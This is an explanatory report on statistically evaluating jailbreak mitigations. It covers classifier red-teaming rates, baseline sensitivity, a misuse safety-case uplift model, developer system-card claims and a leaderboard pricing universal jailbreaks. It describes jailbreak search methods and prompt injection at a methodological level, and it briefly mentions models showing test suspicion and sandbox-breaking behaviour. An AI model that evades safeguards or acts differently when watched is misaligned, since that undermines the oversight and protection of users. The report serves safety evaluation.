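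They applied this to GPT-4o mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, with 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench. The model almost always refused most of them, but with a probability of 0.9, at least one request had a refusal rate below 2%, so an attacker could get an answer to it on almost every attempt. Such a request is hard to detect from the average, and a single run shows only that the model failed to refuse it once. A mitigation could lower the average success rate substantially and do nothing for this request, so testers should compare the worst case with and without the mitigation.

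The researchers also use the posteriors to choose which request to run next, favouring those that should reduce uncertainty most. On JailbreakBench, this did not help with counting the requests that had a refusal rate above 95%, because nearly all the requests gave similar results. With thresholds of 80% or lower, it reduced the number of attempts by 54% to 84%. To compare two systems, they recommend choosing each request by how much it should inform the comparison and sending it to both. In a simulation with a small budget, this identified the better system in 84% of runs, compared with 73% when cycling through the requests in turn.

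Kher and colleagues treat the requests as fixed and independent, so the results describe only those 100 requests. A request outside the benchmark could be worse than any of them.

### Rare successes in red teaming

Red teamers may send hundreds of thousands of queries to a well-defended system and find only a few serious weaknesses. The number found follows a Poisson distribution if weaknesses are found independently and at a constant rate λ per thousand queries. The conjugate prior for λ is a Gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a − 1) × e^(−bλ). After x discoveries in N thousand queries, the posterior is Gamma(a + x, b + N). Setting a to 1 and b to 0 gives a flat prior.

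*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports counts for four versions of Anthropic's classifiers. The last-generation system checks inputs and outputs separately. The exchange classifier checks each response together with the prompt. The two-stage system sends only suspicious exchanges to its second classifier, which takes more compute. The production system replaces the first stage with a probe of the model's internal activity. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper gives no intervals for the discovery rates, so the intervals in the table come from the Gamma-Poisson model with a flat prior.

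| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% credible interval | Probability of a lower rate than the last generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.011 to 0.032 | |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.032 | 79% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.021 | 92% |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.001 to 0.028 | 88% |

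The production system's measured rate is 73% lower than the last generation's, but the probability that its true rate is at most half the last generation's is only 57%, and the probability that it is better than the two-stage system is only 58%. The choice of prior also matters when there is only one discovery. A prior proportional to 1/λ, which favours very low rates, raises the probability that the production system is better than the last generation from 88% to 96%.

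These probabilities assume that queries in every campaign were equally likely to find a weakness, but the campaigns differed. The classifiers guarded three different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifier matters more than the model behind it. For the two-stage and production systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave red teamers practice questions with marking guides. They also stopped counting queries against a credit allowance.

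Better guidance and larger rewards would probably make each query more productive, and so make the newer systems look worse than they are. Free queries could have the opposite effect, if red teamers sent more of them with less thought. Suppose each query to the production system was half as likely to find a weakness as a query to the last-generation system, for reasons unrelated to the classifiers. The 198,000 queries would then count as 99,000, and the probability that the production system is better would fall from 88% to 57%. A model can include a prior for this difference in productivity, but the counts don't measure its size, so more queries of the same kind would not remove the uncertainty.

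The classifier also affects which queries are counted. The researchers counted only queries from users with a refusal rate above 5%, to exclude people who were not really red teaming. A classifier that refuses less often could therefore reduce the number of queries counted, even if users behaved the same way.

The rate also depends on the attacker's skill. No one in the bounty programme found a single jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in detail, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The rate of five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries therefore applies to the programme's participants and would be different for a better-equipped attacker.

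### Objections to Bayesian models

Critics usually object that the answer depends on a chosen prior. Luettgau and colleagues reply that a stated prior is open to criticism, and that testers can check it before the test by simulating results from it to see whether they look realistic. Bowyer and colleagues share some of this concern about subjective priors and use uniform ones. They found that intervals from uniform priors were generally at least as reliable as the textbook intervals, even when the true rates came from a different distribution.

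These replies are more convincing for some claims than for others. In the invented case, the probability that the mitigation reduced the rate at all stayed between 87% and 99% under every prior tried. The probability that it at least halved the rate ranged from 7% to 85%, so with 20 baseline tests it would be misleading to report a single figure for that claim. Testers should report such a claim under several priors, including one that a critic of the mitigation would accept, and say where the conclusion changes. If they use Bayes factors, they should also vary the type of prior, because Dablander and colleagues found cases in which no reasonable setting of the independent priors came close to the result from linked ones. More data eventually makes posterior distributions agree, but the choice of prior still affects Bayes factors in large samples.

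Another objection is that a figure such as 99.4% suggests more precision than the test can support. The basic model accounts only for chance variation in which requests succeed. Testers can extend it to account for judge errors and groups of similar requests, and they can check whether it predicts data like those observed. These checks will not show whether the attacks were too weak or whether the mitigated system was compared with the wrong unmitigated one.

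An analyst can assign a probability to these problems too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the comparison is so flawed that its result is worthless, in which case the mitigation is as likely to raise the rate as to lower it. The probability of a reduction is then 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 94%. The 10% is a guess, but leaving it out assumes there is no chance of such a flaw.

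## Testing how far the conclusion depends on the baseline

In a sensitivity analysis, the evaluator works out how wrong the baseline estimate would have to be to change the conclusion, then judges whether an error of that size is plausible.

### Finding the tipping point

The tipping point is the value of an assumption at which the conclusion changes. In the invented case, 6 of 20 requests succeed without the mitigation and 20 of 200 succeed with it. If the mitigated rate is exactly 10%, the tipping point is a true baseline of 10%. But the 95% interval for the mitigated rate reaches about 15%, so the claim of a reduction is in doubt if the true baseline is below 15%. With a uniform prior on the baseline, the posterior probability that it is below 15% is about 3%.

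Stronger claims have higher tipping points. The probabilities in the table come from the same posterior distribution for the baseline.

| Claim | Tipping point if the mitigated rate is 10% | Probability of a lower baseline | Tipping point if the mitigated rate is 15% | Probability of a lower baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mitigation lowers the rate | 10% | 0.3% | 15% | 3% |
| It lowers the rate by at least 10 points | 20% | 11% | 25% | 26% |
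| It at least halves the rate | 20% | 11% | 30% | 45% |

These probabilities depend on the prior. With the sceptical prior from the last section, Beta(2, 18), the probability of a baseline below 15% rises from 3% to 22%. The tipping points do not depend on the prior, so testers should report the tipping point itself and let readers compare it with their own views about the baseline.

*A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* reports two thresholds of this kind for a simulated medical registry in which some patients never returned their questionnaires. The estimated benefit fell to zero if the missing patients in the treatment group were 7.2 points worse off than predicted, but the confidence interval included zero at 4.7 points. The observed differences between patients who did and did not respond corresponded to 4 to 6 points, so an error of 4.7 points was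 quite possible and one of 7.2 was borderline.

A tipping point is most useful when testers can describe what would have to be true to reach it. *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) describes a trial of the cancer drug sotorasib in which some patients in the comparison group dropped out early. To overturn the result, those patients would have had to do considerably better than the patients on sotorasib, which was improbable because they were unlikely to have had access to a better drug. In the invented case, a baseline estimate of 15% would mean 3 successes in 20 instead of 6. Three of the six recorded successes would have to be judge errors or answers to harmless requests, which testers can check by reading the six responses.

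### Varying the baseline and the judge together

Two errors can together overturn a conclusion that neither would overturn alone. The next table varies both the judge's false positive rate (FPR) and the baseline rate the judge would report in a very large test. In every cell, the judge reports a mitigated rate of 10% and catches 90% of real successes on both systems. The cells show the corrected relative reduction.

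| Baseline reported by the judge | FPR of 0 | FPR of 0.05 on both systems | FPR of 0.08 on both systems | FPR of 0.05 without the mitigation, 0 with it | FPR of 0.08 without the mitigation, 0 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 17% | 29% | 50% | 35% increase | 128% increase |
| 15% | 33% | 50% | 71% | 6% | 30% increase |
| 20% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 37% | 24% |
| 30% | 67% | 80% | 91% | 62% | 59% |
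| 50% | 80% | 89% | 95% | 79% | 78% |

If the judge makes the same errors on both systems, false positives hide part of the reduction but can't reverse its direction. The last two columns are more worrying, and could apply if the mitigation replaces most responses with a fixed notice. With an FPR of 0.08 on the unmitigated system alone, the judge's baseline rate at which the reduction disappears rises from 10% to about 17%. Under a uniform prior, the probability that the baseline rate is below this threshold rises from 0.3% to about 5%.

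At the measured baseline of 30%, the relative reduction in the table is between 59% and 91%, so the mitigation at least halves the jailbreak success rate for all the judge errors considered. This no longer holds in every case if the baseline is also uncertain. For baselines between 15% and 50%, close to the 95% credible interval, the results range from a 30% increase to a 95% reduction.

Testers can carry out the whole analysis in five steps:

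1. State the claim as an inequality, such as "the mitigated rate is at most half the baseline rate".
2. Hold everything else at its estimate and solve for the baseline at which the claim fails. Repeat this with the upper limit for the mitigated rate.
3. Describe what would have to be true for the baseline to be that low, and check whatever can be checked.
4. Choose plausible ranges for the baseline and the judge's error rates before looking at the results, and calculate the reduction for each combination.
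5. Report the lowest and highest results, and say which combinations reverse the conclusion.

### When nobody measured the baseline

An outside tester who can't switch the mitigation off can measure only the jailbreak success rate with it on. If that rate is 10%, the mitigation could have done anything from raising the rate by 10 points to lowering it by 90, because the baseline could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Assuming that the mitigation can't make jailbreaks easier rules out an increase, but it takes for granted part of what the test was meant to show.

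The upper limit is more useful. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* points out that a risk ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the baseline risk, because no risk can exceed 100%. For the same reason, a mitigation with a mitigated rate of 10% can't have achieved a relative reduction of more than 90%. Readers can also work out the baseline that a claimed reduction implies:

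implied baseline = mitigated rate / (1 − relative reduction)

If jailbreaks succeed 10% of the time with the mitigation in place, a claimed 80% reduction implies a baseline of 50%, and a claimed 95% reduction implies a baseline of 200%, which is impossible.

Results from a helpful-only model can narrow the range of plausible baselines. If the same attacks succeed on 40% of requests to that model, the baseline is probably no higher than 40%. If the success rate with the mitigation is 10%, the relative reduction would then be at most 75%.

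Sometimes testers measured a baseline but lost part of the results. Suppose they sent 50 requests to the unmitigated system, judged 20 of the responses, found 6 successes, and lost the other 30 responses. The success rate on all 50 is between 12% (if every lost response was a failure) and 72% (if every one was a success). *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* explains that researchers can turn such bounds into a tipping point by solving for the assumption at which the effect could change sign. Here, the rate on all 50 requests falls to 15% only if about 5% of the lost responses were successes, compared with 30% of those judged. Such a gap would be surprising if a server fault had deleted responses at random, but not if the judge had failed to process the long, confused ones.

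### Borrowing a baseline from another paper

A published success rate for the same model depends on the judge and the number of attempts used to measure it, so it can be a poor substitute for a missing baseline. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to the open-weight model Vicuna 7B, the success rate was 30%, 24% or 4%, depending on which of three judges scored the responses. Compared with these baselines, a mitigated rate of 10% would be a 67% reduction, a 58% reduction or a 150% increase. For Llama 2, the success rate measured by the language-model judge rose from 0% with one response per request to 50% with 100 responses. Nguyen and colleagues advise running the baseline with the same generation settings and number of responses as the attack.

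Even with matching settings, a published rate may not be reproducible. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which describes an automated system that turns jailbreak papers into working code, compared published success rates with its own results in matched settings. Sixteen attacks succeeded more often than published and 14 less often. The average difference was close to zero, but the typical gap in either direction was 5.7 percentage points, and the extremes were 16 points lower and 20 points higher. If a borrowed baseline of 30% were off by these extremes, the true value would be 14% or 50%, and the relative reduction would be 29% or 80%.

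Medical researchers face the same problem when they can't recruit a control group and use patients from earlier studies instead. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (Gu, Guo and Zhang, 2026) organises checks around whether the borrowed data were appropriate to use, how much they contributed to the result, and whether the conclusion holds when the data and methods change. The checks include leaving out one source at a time, repeating the analysis without any borrowed data, and shifting the data from the most influential source until the conclusion changes.

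Suppose testers add a published baseline of 30%, from 200 requests, to their own 6 successes in 20, and count each published request as a quarter of a new one. The published result then counts as 50 requests and supplies 71% of the information about the baseline. Without it, the 95% credible interval widens to 15% to 52%. The combined estimate would fall to 15% if the published rate were 9% instead of 30%. It would fall to 20%, where the claim of halving fails, if the published rate were 16%. That 14-point error is within the range that *Jailbreak Foundry* found.

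Borrowing a comparison of success rates with and without a mitigation is usually safer than borrowing a single rate. Song, Altman and colleagues (2003), in *Validity of indirect comparison for estimating efficacy of competing interventions*, tested a method that compares two treatments through their effects relative to a third by checking its results against trials that compared the two directly. Suppose one paper reports that mitigation A lowers the jailbreak success rate from 30% to 10%, and another reports that mitigation B lowers it from 50% to 25% on the same model with a harsher judge. If we compare only the mitigated rates, A appears to allow 40% as many successes as B. If we instead divide A's ratio of mitigated to unmitigated success (0.33) by B's (0.50), the figure is 67%. This removes differences between the papers that multiply both rates equally, but it assumes that a mitigation's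 relative effect is the same at different baselines.

### Whether a relative reduction holds at another baseline

A developer who measured a fall in the jailbreak success rate from 30% to 10% may want to predict the rate with the mitigation for a more or less vulnerable model. The prediction depends on which measure of the mitigation's effect stays constant between models.

| Measure held constant | Prediction for a baseline of 5% | Prediction for a baseline of 60% | Prediction for a baseline of 90% |
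|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute reduction (20 points) | impossible | 40% | 70% |
| Ratio of success rates (0.33) | 1.7% | 20% | 30% |
| Ratio of failure rates (1.29) | impossible | 49% | 87% |
| Odds ratio (0.26) | 1.3% | 28% | 70% |

*The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (2016) warns that holding a risk ratio or risk difference constant can lead to impossible probabilities. The odds ratio avoids this problem, and *Controversy and Debate* recommends that medical researchers replace the relative risk with it and use it to calculate the absolute risk at each baseline. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) repeats the argument that the odds ratio, unlike the risk ratio, can stay constant across widely varying baselines.

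A measure that could stay constant across baselines may still vary in practice. *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* (Xiao, 2021) examined how odds ratios and risk ratios varied with baseline risk in 20,198 meta-analyses (combined analyses of several trials). It rejects the claim that odds ratios are portable and calls the argument for that claim circular, because the argument starts from a model in which the odds ratio is constant. *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment* (Wang, Boissel and Nony, 2009) notes that no theory supports treating either measure as constant, and proposes a curved relationship in which patients at moderate risk benefit most.

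Knowing how a treatment works can help in choosing between the table's two ratios, which disagree because one counts successes and the other counts failures. Mindel Sheps discussed this problem in 1958 in terms of counting the dead or the living. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, use causal models to show that Sheps's preferred ratio stays the same between groups of patients under certain biological conditions. The equivalent for a mitigation would be a filter that stops two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed and never helps one that would have failed. If the filter stops the same share on each system, the ratio of success rates stays at 0.33.

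Whether the share of successful jailbreaks that a mitigation prevents stays the same depends on why the baselines differ. It stays the same if one test merely contains more attacks that could never have worked, but usually changes if one test allows more attempts per request. A filter trained on known jailbreaks may also stop a smaller share on a model that is more vulnerable because new kinds of attack work on it.

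Colnet and colleagues collect conflicting opinions on which measure is most stable. One suggestion is that none may be stable, and that researchers should report the effect at each level of baseline risk. Testers can do something similar by reporting the reduction separately for each attack type and attempt budget.

### The false correlation between effect and baseline

Plotting relative reductions against baselines across many systems can produce a convincing but false pattern in which the mitigation seems to work better on more vulnerable systems. This can happen because each reduction is calculated from the same measured baseline it is plotted against. If chance makes that baseline too high, it also makes the reduction too large.

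Suppose many teams test the same mitigation on different systems, and the true jailbreak success rate on every system is 30% without it and 10% with it. Each team sends 20 requests to the unmitigated system and 200 to the mitigated one. About one team in ten will see three or fewer baseline successes, and about as many will see nine or more. If the measured mitigated rate is 10%, three successes give a relative reduction of 33% and nine give 78%. Across the teams, the correlation between the measured baseline and the measured absolute reduction will be about 0.98, although the mitigation works equally well everywhere. With 200 requests to each system, it will still be about 0.84, because all the differences in this example are due to chance. Real differences between the baselines would weaken the false pattern.

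Sharp, Thompson and Altman warned medical researchers about this in the *BMJ* in the 1990s. They added that a popular alternative, plotting the treated group's rate against the control group's, is still biased in most circumstances. They recommended more complex statistical models or, preferably, studying how the effect depends on measured characteristics of the patients. For jailbreaks, the characteristics could be the model's size, its reasoning setting or the type of attack. Another solution is to split the baseline requests at random and use one half to place each system on the horizontal axis and the other half to calculate the reduction.

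In *Statistics in Medicine*, Sharp and Thompson developed a Bayesian model that treats the baseline risk as unknown. It can estimate the baseline risk at which a treatment changes from beneficial to harmful, along with the uncertainty in that estimate.

The direction of a pattern helps to show whether the artefact could explain it. *Cardiovascular event rate modifies response to pharmacologic LDL-C lowering in primary prevention* compared 17 trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs. For the same fall in cholesterol, the relative reduction in cardiovascular events was 36% where 1% of the placebo group had an event each year, and 13% where 3% did. Chance errors in the placebo rates would tend to produce larger reductions at higher baselines, so they are unlikely to explain this pattern. The trials may have differed in other ways, but a developer who applied the 36% reduction to the higher-risk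 group in such a case would have overestimated the benefit nearly threefold.

### Decisions that need the baseline

Whether a mitigation helped depends on the baseline by definition. The baseline also affects whether the mitigation is worth using, because the benefit grows with the number of attacks it prevents, while the drawbacks may not. *Multivariable risk prediction can greatly enhance the statistical power* gives an example of a treatment that halves patients' five-year risk but causes three serious complications a year per 1,000 people. Over five years that is 15 complications per 1,000, so the treatment does more harm than good if the baseline risk is below 3%.

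The main drawback of a classifier is often that it blocks harmless requests. Suppose a developer receives 10,000 harmless requests for every jailbreak attempt, and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, or 40 per attempt. If it lowers the jailbreak success rate from 30% to 10%, it blocks 200 harmless requests for each successful jailbreak it prevents. If the baseline is really 12%, the reduction is only 2 points, and it blocks 2,000 for each one. A developer who will accept at most 500 needs a reduction of at least 8 points, so the baseline must be at least 18%. In the invented case, the posterior probability that the baseline is below 18% is about 7%, so the classifier is probably worth keeping by that standard.

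The decision to release the system depends instead on the residual risk, the risk that remains with the mitigation in place.

### The misuse safety case and its uplift model

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues shows how a developer could argue that an AI assistant with safeguards adds less than a stated amount of expected harm, measured, for example, in deaths per year. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this example as a way to connect test results with release decisions.

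The example compares a pre-mitigation assistant, a helpful-only model, with the post-mitigation assistant, which has all its safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents a route to large-scale harm, and red teamers try to get the post-mitigation assistant to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the pre-mitigation assistant's answer. For each red teamer, this gives a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards. The developer tests account bans separately, adds the time red teamers would lose to them, and combines the curves.

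The uplift model converts this effort into risk. It considers novices with little expertise and less than $30,000, who each spend at least two weeks trying to cause harm. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the expected damage from a success (D), and the distribution of time that novices are willing to spend, f(t). If p(t) is the probability of success after time t, the annual risk is:

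risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer needs this probability for three situations: no assistant, the pre-mitigation assistant and the post-mitigation assistant. Experts estimate the first two, using tests of dangerous capabilities for the second. The third comes from slowing the second down:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here Q is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day with the pre-mitigation assistant, and E(r) is the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. A novice makes the same progress as before but takes longer, so some give up before succeeding. The assistant's uplift is the post-mitigation risk minus the risk with no assistant. (The paper's printed formula for the risk with no assistant contains p_pre, but its definitions imply that this should be the probability without an assistant.)

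This model does not use the 30% baseline from the invented case, so a poor estimate of it does not affect the result. The result does depend on how much the pre-mitigation assistant would help a novice, and any error in that estimate directly affects the estimated residual risk. Suppose every novice spends 100 days, with a 3% chance of success without an assistant. With the pre-mitigation assistant, the chance grows by 0.1 percentage points a day. Novices make two requests per day of work, and each request takes an extra half day of evasion on the guarded system, so the safeguards double the time they need.

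| Estimates used | Success with the pre-mitigation assistant | Success with the guarded assistant | Increase over no assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 10% | 5% | 2 points |
| Pre-mitigation assistant twice as helpful | 20% | 10% | 7 points |
| One request a day (Q = 1) | 10% | 6.7% | 3.7 points |
| Four requests a day (Q = 4) | 10% | 3.3% | 0.3 points |

The red-team results are the same in every row. Doubling the estimated helpfulness of the pre-mitigation assistant more than triples the guarded assistant's uplift, because the 3% chance without an assistant stays the same.

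Clymer and colleagues recommend an upper limit for Q, the number of requests per day, as the cautious choice. But if p_pre stays fixed, a higher Q lowers the estimated risk, because novices then need to evade the safeguards more often to make the same progress. Developers should therefore vary Q and p_pre together.

Testers also grade jailbroken answers against the pre-mitigation assistant's answers. If they elicit poor answers from that assistant, they will underestimate p_pre and make the system look safer than it is. They will also give full marks to mediocre jailbroken answers, which makes the safeguards look easier to evade than they are. These errors work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

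The estimate also matters when Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a simple method of changing any harmful request so that the system answers it as if it had no safeguards. In the simulation, risk took three months to cross the threshold, long enough for a developer who had promised to respond within one month. The assistant behaves like the pre-mitigation version once the jailbreak appears, so risk would cross the threshold sooner if that version were more helpful.

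Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They accept that some of its assumptions are false, such as that novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, but think developers can make all the assumptions cautious. They also warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies. A developer could instead calculate the uplift over a range of values for p_pre and report the value at which the uplift crosses the threshold. If the risk stays acceptable even without safeguards, the developer can argue that the AI model isn't capable enough to need them, an alternative that the AI Security Institute mentions.

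### Judging by residual risk alone

The safety case sets its threshold on the risk that remains, and there are good reasons to ignore how much a mitigation reduced the success rate when deciding whether to release a model. Successful attacks harm people however many others the mitigation stopped. Rewarding large reductions also favours developers who start with unsafe models. Lowering the success rate from 60% to 15% is a 75% reduction, while lowering it from 8% to 4% is only a 50% reduction, but the second system is safer against those attacks. Also, outside testers can often measure the success rate with the mitigation but not without it.

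These reasons settle which number developers should base a release decision on, but developers still need baselines to choose between mitigations and to drop those that add cost without lowering risk. They also need to know why a jailbreak success rate is low to predict whether it will stay low. If a model gives no harmful help because it lacks the knowledge, its successor may be dangerous even with the same classifier, but if the classifier is blocking that help, keeping it in place matters much more.

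The residual rate is hard to interpret without testing the unmitigated system. If a red team succeeds on 1% of requests with the mitigation, either the mitigation is strong or the red team is weak. Clymer and colleagues rely on red teamers who are more skilled than the novices they represent, and cite the red teamers' credentials and incentives as evidence. Running the same team's attacks with the mitigation switched off would test their skill directly, and would not take many requests. For example, six successes in 20 requests would be too few to measure how much the mitigation reduces the success rate, but enough to show that the attacks can work.

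## Reporting the result, and reading other people's reports

Developers describe their safeguards mainly in launch announcements and in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, developers usually compare a new model with its predecessor, which can show an improvement but not whether a particular mitigation caused it.

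### Developers' claims in autumn 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, a relative reduction of 79%. OpenAI did not report the number of requests or a confidence interval, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Even with only 200 requests per model, the 95% intervals would be about 34% to 48% and 5% to 13%.

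The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. OpenAI credits new training techniques, but Astra differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in other ways too, so measuring how much those techniques contributed would require a version of Astra trained without them. Also, a request the model doesn't refuse isn't necessarily a successful jailbreak, because the answer may be useless or a classifier may block it.

In a separate safety overview, OpenAI cites offline tests and a programme of jailbreak "testing and remediation" to support its claim that Astra is more robust. Remediation means fixing the weaknesses that testers find, so the final test needs attacks developed after the last fix. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to it that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The caution concerns alignment tests, but it applies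 equally to jailbreak tests.

Anthropic is well placed to measure a baseline because it releases the same model with two levels of safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two have identical weights. Fable, the public version, has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, which Anthropic relaxes in Mythos for vetted organisations. Running the same attacks on both would isolate the effect of those safeguards. The card's executive summary reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but gives no jailbreak success rate for either version. It also mentions one comparison with and without a mitigation, in which safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, but it doesn't give the size of the improvement.

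Anyone who uses Mythos 5.1 as a baseline needs to know exactly which safeguards it lacks. In one part of the card, Anthropic describes the model as having more permissive safeguards, and in another as having none. Anthropic also mentions a separate helpful-only version.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic kept this arrangement in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and described the safeguards as equally robust. Fewer blocks are an improvement if the extra requests getting through are harmless, so readers need evidence that the safeguards are equally robust. Showing this takes a large test. If 10 of 200 attacks succeeded on each version, the 95%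 interval for the difference would run from −4.6 to 4.6 percentage points, so the true success rate could have almost doubled.

Help Net Security also reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. If a model refuses more when it suspects a test, and a mitigation makes it more suspicious, part of the measured reduction in jailbreak success may disappear in ordinary use. Testers can report how often each system expresses this suspicion.

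Gray Swan (2026), a security company, runs a public tracker that provides independent figures for Google's Gemini 4 models. One of its 17 benchmarks covers indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the model reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Stating the number of attempts is good practice because the comparison depends on it. Nemotron's rate is about 41 times Argon's at 15 attacks, but it would be about 110 times Argon's at one attack if attacks on each model were independent and equally likely to succeed. The article includes no rates without safeguards, so these figures cannot show how much of Argon's low rate is due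 to a particular mitigation.

### What the published guidance recommends

The AI Security Institute recommends a five-step process:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful help, some keep attackers from using the system at all, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards work, with third parties either producing it or reviewing it.
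4. Plan regular reassessment, because people will develop new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

None of the steps in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* requires a success rate without the safeguards. That is reasonable for a release decision, but the paper also suggests red-teaming individual safeguards, which does require a baseline. A question about the baseline would be easy to add to the template of questions for developers that comes with the paper.

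In 2026, the research organisation GovAI published seven recommendations in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. GovAI wants developers to test safeguards on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk, and to report how often the safeguards block harmless requests. Developers should also report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs after a bypass. They should do this for each major deployment, since one model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

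GovAI's summary of these recommendations does not mention a success rate without safeguards. Shared benchmarks would let readers compare different companies' systems, but any difference would reflect the models as well as their safeguards. The recommendation about performance after a bypass comes closer to a baseline, because it concerns how much help an attacker could get if the safeguards failed. The misuse safety case in the previous section needed a similar estimate.

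The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes its aim as a common method for measuring how severe a jailbreak of a model's cybersecurity safeguards is. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the draft before then. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* sets out four scores, each from 0 to 3:

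| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Similar to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

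The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and the capability gain score limits how much the others can change that rating. To score capability gain, a tester must know what attackers can already do with other tools and what the model can do without safeguards. These serve as baselines, but neither is an attack success rate. The framework rates one jailbreak at a time, so a mitigation could stop 99% of attacks and still leave a critical jailbreak in place.

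The ratings also change as other tools improve. A jailbreak that offers an advantage in 2026 may offer none in 2028 and then score zero for capability gain, even if it still works. Anthropic's draft severity framework, published in July, would also use a moving baseline, according to Tom's Hardware. A fall in the number of critical jailbreaks from one year to the next therefore doesn't by itself show that safeguards have improved.

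The Forum uses "baseline" to mean the set of existing tools, but in MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* it again means performance without an attack.

### Measuring the cost of a jailbreak

Testers can avoid needing a baseline rate by measuring how much an attacker has to spend. FAR.AI did this for four leading models in July 2026, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and built a tool to combine them. The tool assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer specified another 500.

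The tests covered requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive weapons, and about cyberattacks. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. Those that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half went on to the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

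| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The average cost per universal jailbreak is the money spent on a search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. It depends heavily on how the attacks are chosen. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those the expert chose.

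A reported cost also depends on how cost is defined. For cyberattack requests on Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's announcement quotes an average of $24. Timm and colleagues also modelled the cost to an attacker who screens each combination on eight requests, confirms the survivors on about 100 and stops at the first that passes. Their estimate, which they adjusted upwards when the successful combinations were near-duplicates of one another, is $206 for the same model and domain.

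Timm and colleagues checked whether such choices affected the ranking. Across different screening rules, the median cost to break Grok 4.5 ranged from $120 to $925, and the median cost to break Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from $285 to $3,300. Every setting ranked the models in the same order, with Grok cheaper to break than Gemini, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts. The dollar cost also falls when a developer cuts its prices, even if the safeguards stay the same, so testers should also report the number of combinations tried.

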